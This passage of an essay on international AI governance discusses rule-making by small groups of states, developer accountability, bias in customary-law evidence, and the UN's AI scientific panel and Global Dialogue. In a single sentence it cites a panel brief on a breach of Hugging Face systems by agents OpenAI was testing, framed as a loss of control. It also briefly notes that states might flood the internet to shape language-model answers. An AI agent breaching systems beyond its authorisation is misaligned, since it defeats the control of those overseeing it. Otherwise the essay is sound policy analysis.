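| Restrains its makers | A promise between the United States and China that only humans will order a nuclear strike | Nothing directly, though it may displace a stricter rule |
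| Restrains newcomers | A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models | Perhaps their cheapest route to advanced AI |
| Permits a risk | A right to release a model worldwide once its home state has approved it | Exposure to harm they never accepted |

The argument against rules made by a few is weak for the nuclear promise, because the two governments are giving up their own freedom. It is strongest for the release right, where the makers would keep most of the profit and spread the danger to others. A ban on publishing weights falls between the two, because it might protect other states from misuse but also hold them back.

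### Rules that suit their makers

A small group can easily write a rule that addresses only its own worries. For example, the announced plans for a US–China incident channel include no provision for warning Brazil if a model were about to disrupt Brazilian hospitals.

A rule isn't defective just because it serves its makers. Every government brings its interests to a negotiation, and governments are more likely to keep rules that serve them. But in a very small group, nobody represents the interests left out. Sometimes this is easy to fix. If two governments are making the rules, for example, they could agree to alert any state that an incident threatens, and would lose little by doing so unless the warning revealed military secrets.

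Rules that lock in an advantage are harder to correct, because the advantage may be the reason the holders wanted the rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly used a fixed date to close the group of recognised nuclear states. An AI rule could lock in an advantage less visibly. According to 王 and 陈, Song also said that open-source AI gives countries in the Global South a way to build systems suited to local needs. A ban on publishing powerful models' weights would remove much of that option, leaving those countries to rent access from American or Chinese companies.

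Safety may still justify such a ban, but only for models that are actually dangerous. A fair ban would define the restricted models by tested capabilities rather than by the developer's nationality, expire unless governments renewed it, and guarantee other countries access to safe services on reasonable terms. If those writing the ban resist all three conditions, outsiders have good reason to suspect that they mainly want to protect their lead.

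### Companies that answer to owners and one government

Private developers raise a problem that a small group of states does not, because a government at least claims to represent its citizens, while a company's directors answer mainly to shareholders. The company itself answers to the government that can regulate it most effectively, which for most leading developers is the US government. People elsewhere can stop buying the product, but this does not protect them from what other customers do with it.

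Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a form of American company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives directors more freedom to spend money on safety, but it does not make them answerable to the public, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

The companies' best reply is that only states can make binding international rules, and states can reject whatever the companies suggest. This is legally correct, but it leaves out the companies' influence on states. At its September meeting, the Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, while 178 UN members have no seat on the Council. Both men had useful things to say, and Sam Altman called for common standards and faster reporting of incidents. But a country that expects to be a victim of such incidents may have just as much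 to add.

Companies sometimes restrain governments, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's demands. More state control of a developer would limit the company's power, but it can simply mean more control by its home state. In either case, outsiders have no one they can call to account. Independent evaluators with the right to publish would help, particularly if they reported to foreign governments as well as to the company and Washington.

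### Whose practice lawyers can find

Custom can favour powerful states even if every state counts equally, because lawyers can use only the state practice they can find. *Customary International Law*, a 2018 paper by the Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni, argues that this is part of a deeper bias. Chimni links the growth of custom since the nineteenth century to the expansion of European capitalism. In his view, some customary rules serve the immediate interests of capitalist states. His example is the duty to treat foreign investors fairly and equitably, which mostly restrains countries that import capital.

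Chimni thinks other rules, including human rights and environmental law, serve global capitalism's long-term interests by helping to stabilise and legitimise it, even when they hinder particular capitalist states. He argues for a new "postmodern" conception of custom that would promote the common good.

The larger theory is hard to test because it is difficult to think of a rule that would count against it. A rule that helps investors supports it, and a rule that restrains them can be explained as a way of making the system acceptable. But Chimni's point about evidence does not depend on the theory. He observes that the practice of third world states is generally less available, which makes it harder to establish customary rules that protect them. A small foreign ministry with paper files leaves a much shorter record than one with hundreds of lawyers and a digital archive.

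Language models might help, because they can search far more material, in more languages, than a lawyer can. Deeks and Hollis, in *Large Language Models and International Law*, tried this with Meta AI and the mid-2024 version of ChatGPT. Some results were impressive. When asked about Nigeria and torture, ChatGPT found the country's treaty commitments, a 2017 statute, and criticism of how well Nigeria enforced them. The questions about custom produced more than forty pages in less than forty minutes.

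The results were much worse when the two scholars asked for proof. ChatGPT had listed ten countries, from South Africa to the Philippines, as supporting a rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups and other private actors. It gave one source for all the Global South positions, a report about violence against gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which had no evidence of any of these countries' views on the rule. When pressed further, it cited a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, but the meeting's published text did not mention state responsibility.

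Today's models are far better at finding and checking documents, so that failure is weak evidence of what they can do now. The more lasting problem is that no model can find a legal opinion that a government never published. Deeks and Hollis also warn that lawyers may begin to treat a model's answer as the law, and that states could respond by filling the internet with material meant to shape those answers. A government with more staff could publish more of it. The states with the best-documented practice would then gain a second advantage from the same archives.

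The same tools could also make it much easier for a small ministry to state its views. When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT for a treaty keeping AI out of nuclear command, it produced what they considered a very credible first draft. Two lawyers in a small foreign ministry could use a model to draft a national position. They would have good reason to check the draft carefully themselves, because the model would come from one of the companies the position was about.

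### What harmed states could gain

The reform closest to existing doctrine would be to count states harmed by a practice as specially affected. Chimni treats the doctrine of specially affected states as a device that helps the Global North dominate customary international law. Sulaiman replies that Chimni himself wants the interests of "rule-takers" to count. Sulaiman has the better view of what the doctrine could become, though Chimni's description is closer to how powerful governments have used it.

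If a rule needs the acceptance of specially affected states, counting harmed states as specially affected would let them block a bad rule, such as a customary right to release dangerous models. It would not help them create a duty to test the models, because the states that hold the technology could block that too.

Joint regional positions depend less on anyone else's agreement. The African Union has published a common position on international law in cyberspace, and it could issue a similar statement on frontier AI, saying that the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers AI models. Its main text on AI at present, a 2024 continental strategy, is more a development plan than a statement of law. Turning policy into legal claims would take little effort and would fill some of the gap in the record that Chimni describes.

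Larger blocs include more states but find it harder to agree. Sulaiman suggests strengthening coalitions such as the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. That group usually speaks together with China, which has its own frontier developers and may not want foreign inspectors examining them. Chimni deliberately does not distinguish China from other third world states. That may be defensible for investment law, but for frontier AI it groups one of the main holders of the technology with the states asking for a say.

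Sulaiman admits that this may sound familiar. In the 1970s, developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to demand a new international economic order and got little of it. He thinks they have more leverage now because richer countries depend on their markets, resources and labour. That is a fair point about trade in general, but in AI most of these countries also depend heavily on richer ones for chips and models.

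Requests for advisory opinions would change who states the law. The climate opinion of 2025 began with a campaign by law students from the Pacific. Vanuatu took it up, and in 2023 the General Assembly agreed to the request without a vote. An opinion on AI could disappoint the states that asked for it, as the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons partly did. But the proceedings are also useful because governments have to write down what they think the law is if they want the Court to consider it. Deeks and Hollis mention a research project that coded more than 10,000 pages of submissions from 91 states and organisations in the climate proceedings. An AI case could add more to the written record of small states' legal views than years of speeches.

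National laws in countries without frontier developers, such as the general AI laws that Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted in late 2025, are also state practice, even when their text originated elsewhere. But Sulaiman complains that governments in the Global South often copy models from the North without asking how they would work at home. He cites South Africa, which subjects disputes with foreign investors to its own law and courts, as an example of a state setting its own terms.

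A small country has little power over a company that can leave its market, but several countries with the same requirements would have more. A law that a government defends only as good policy adds nothing to customary international law, but it would still protect people at home, who may care more about that protection than about the law's effect on international rules.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

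In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that give more countries a part in the discussion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the resolution creating both by consensus, but it appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel has forty experts from all regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, on subjects from security to child safety. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, about a breach of systems at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came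 Together in 2026*, 2026).

This could reduce the advantage that capability holders get from knowing more. A minister in a country with no AI laboratory can now cite an assessment that no single government or company controls. The panel finished its first report in about three months, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years for each cycle.

Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the panel's faster thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. It also reports that four of the forty experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which leaves the panel's independence open to question. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the panel and its membership,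 while the Global North firmly opposed any channel for it. More government control might have led poorer states to trust the panel more and scientists to trust it less.

The artist and critic Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the UN scientific panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. The definition does not decide who is liable for AI, and the panel writes in its report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But governments may copy the definition into their laws, and a law that describes AI as if nobody made it could easily fail to specify who must make it safe.

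The Global Dialogue, a forum for governments that is open to all UN members, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that more than sixty ministers and over a thousand outside organisations took part. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number of states slightly higher, at nearly 170, perhaps because it counts where all the participants came from. By either count, the meeting was far larger than the AI summit at Bletchley Park. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, who co-chaired the meeting with Estonia's ambassador, said that many states had been "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

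Participants in the Dialogue have a say but have not yet decided anything through it, and it cannot produce binding results. Its main product in 2026 was an 18-page summary, which the two chairs released on 8 September. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate the text. For the same reason, it is poor evidence of what any particular state accepts as law.

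The summary shows why negotiation matters. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise for development if governments weigh it against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions need sustained investment.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
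- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

An EJIL: Talk! article found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all stressed international human rights law. These omissions can't be counted as agreement, though they don't amount to opposition. The article also found little in the statements about a forum for keeping AI development from threatening peace or security. According to the article, universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

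That emphasis makes sense for countries whose main experience of frontier AI is that they cannot afford it. It also means that the forum with the widest membership mostly discusses sharing the benefits, while the United States and China discuss the gravest dangers between themselves. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes substantial agreement harder.

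Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and will be expected to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. Governments need not wait for agreement on those. As at the UN's cyber talks, any delegation can use its speech to state what it thinks international law already requires, in this case of states with frontier developers.
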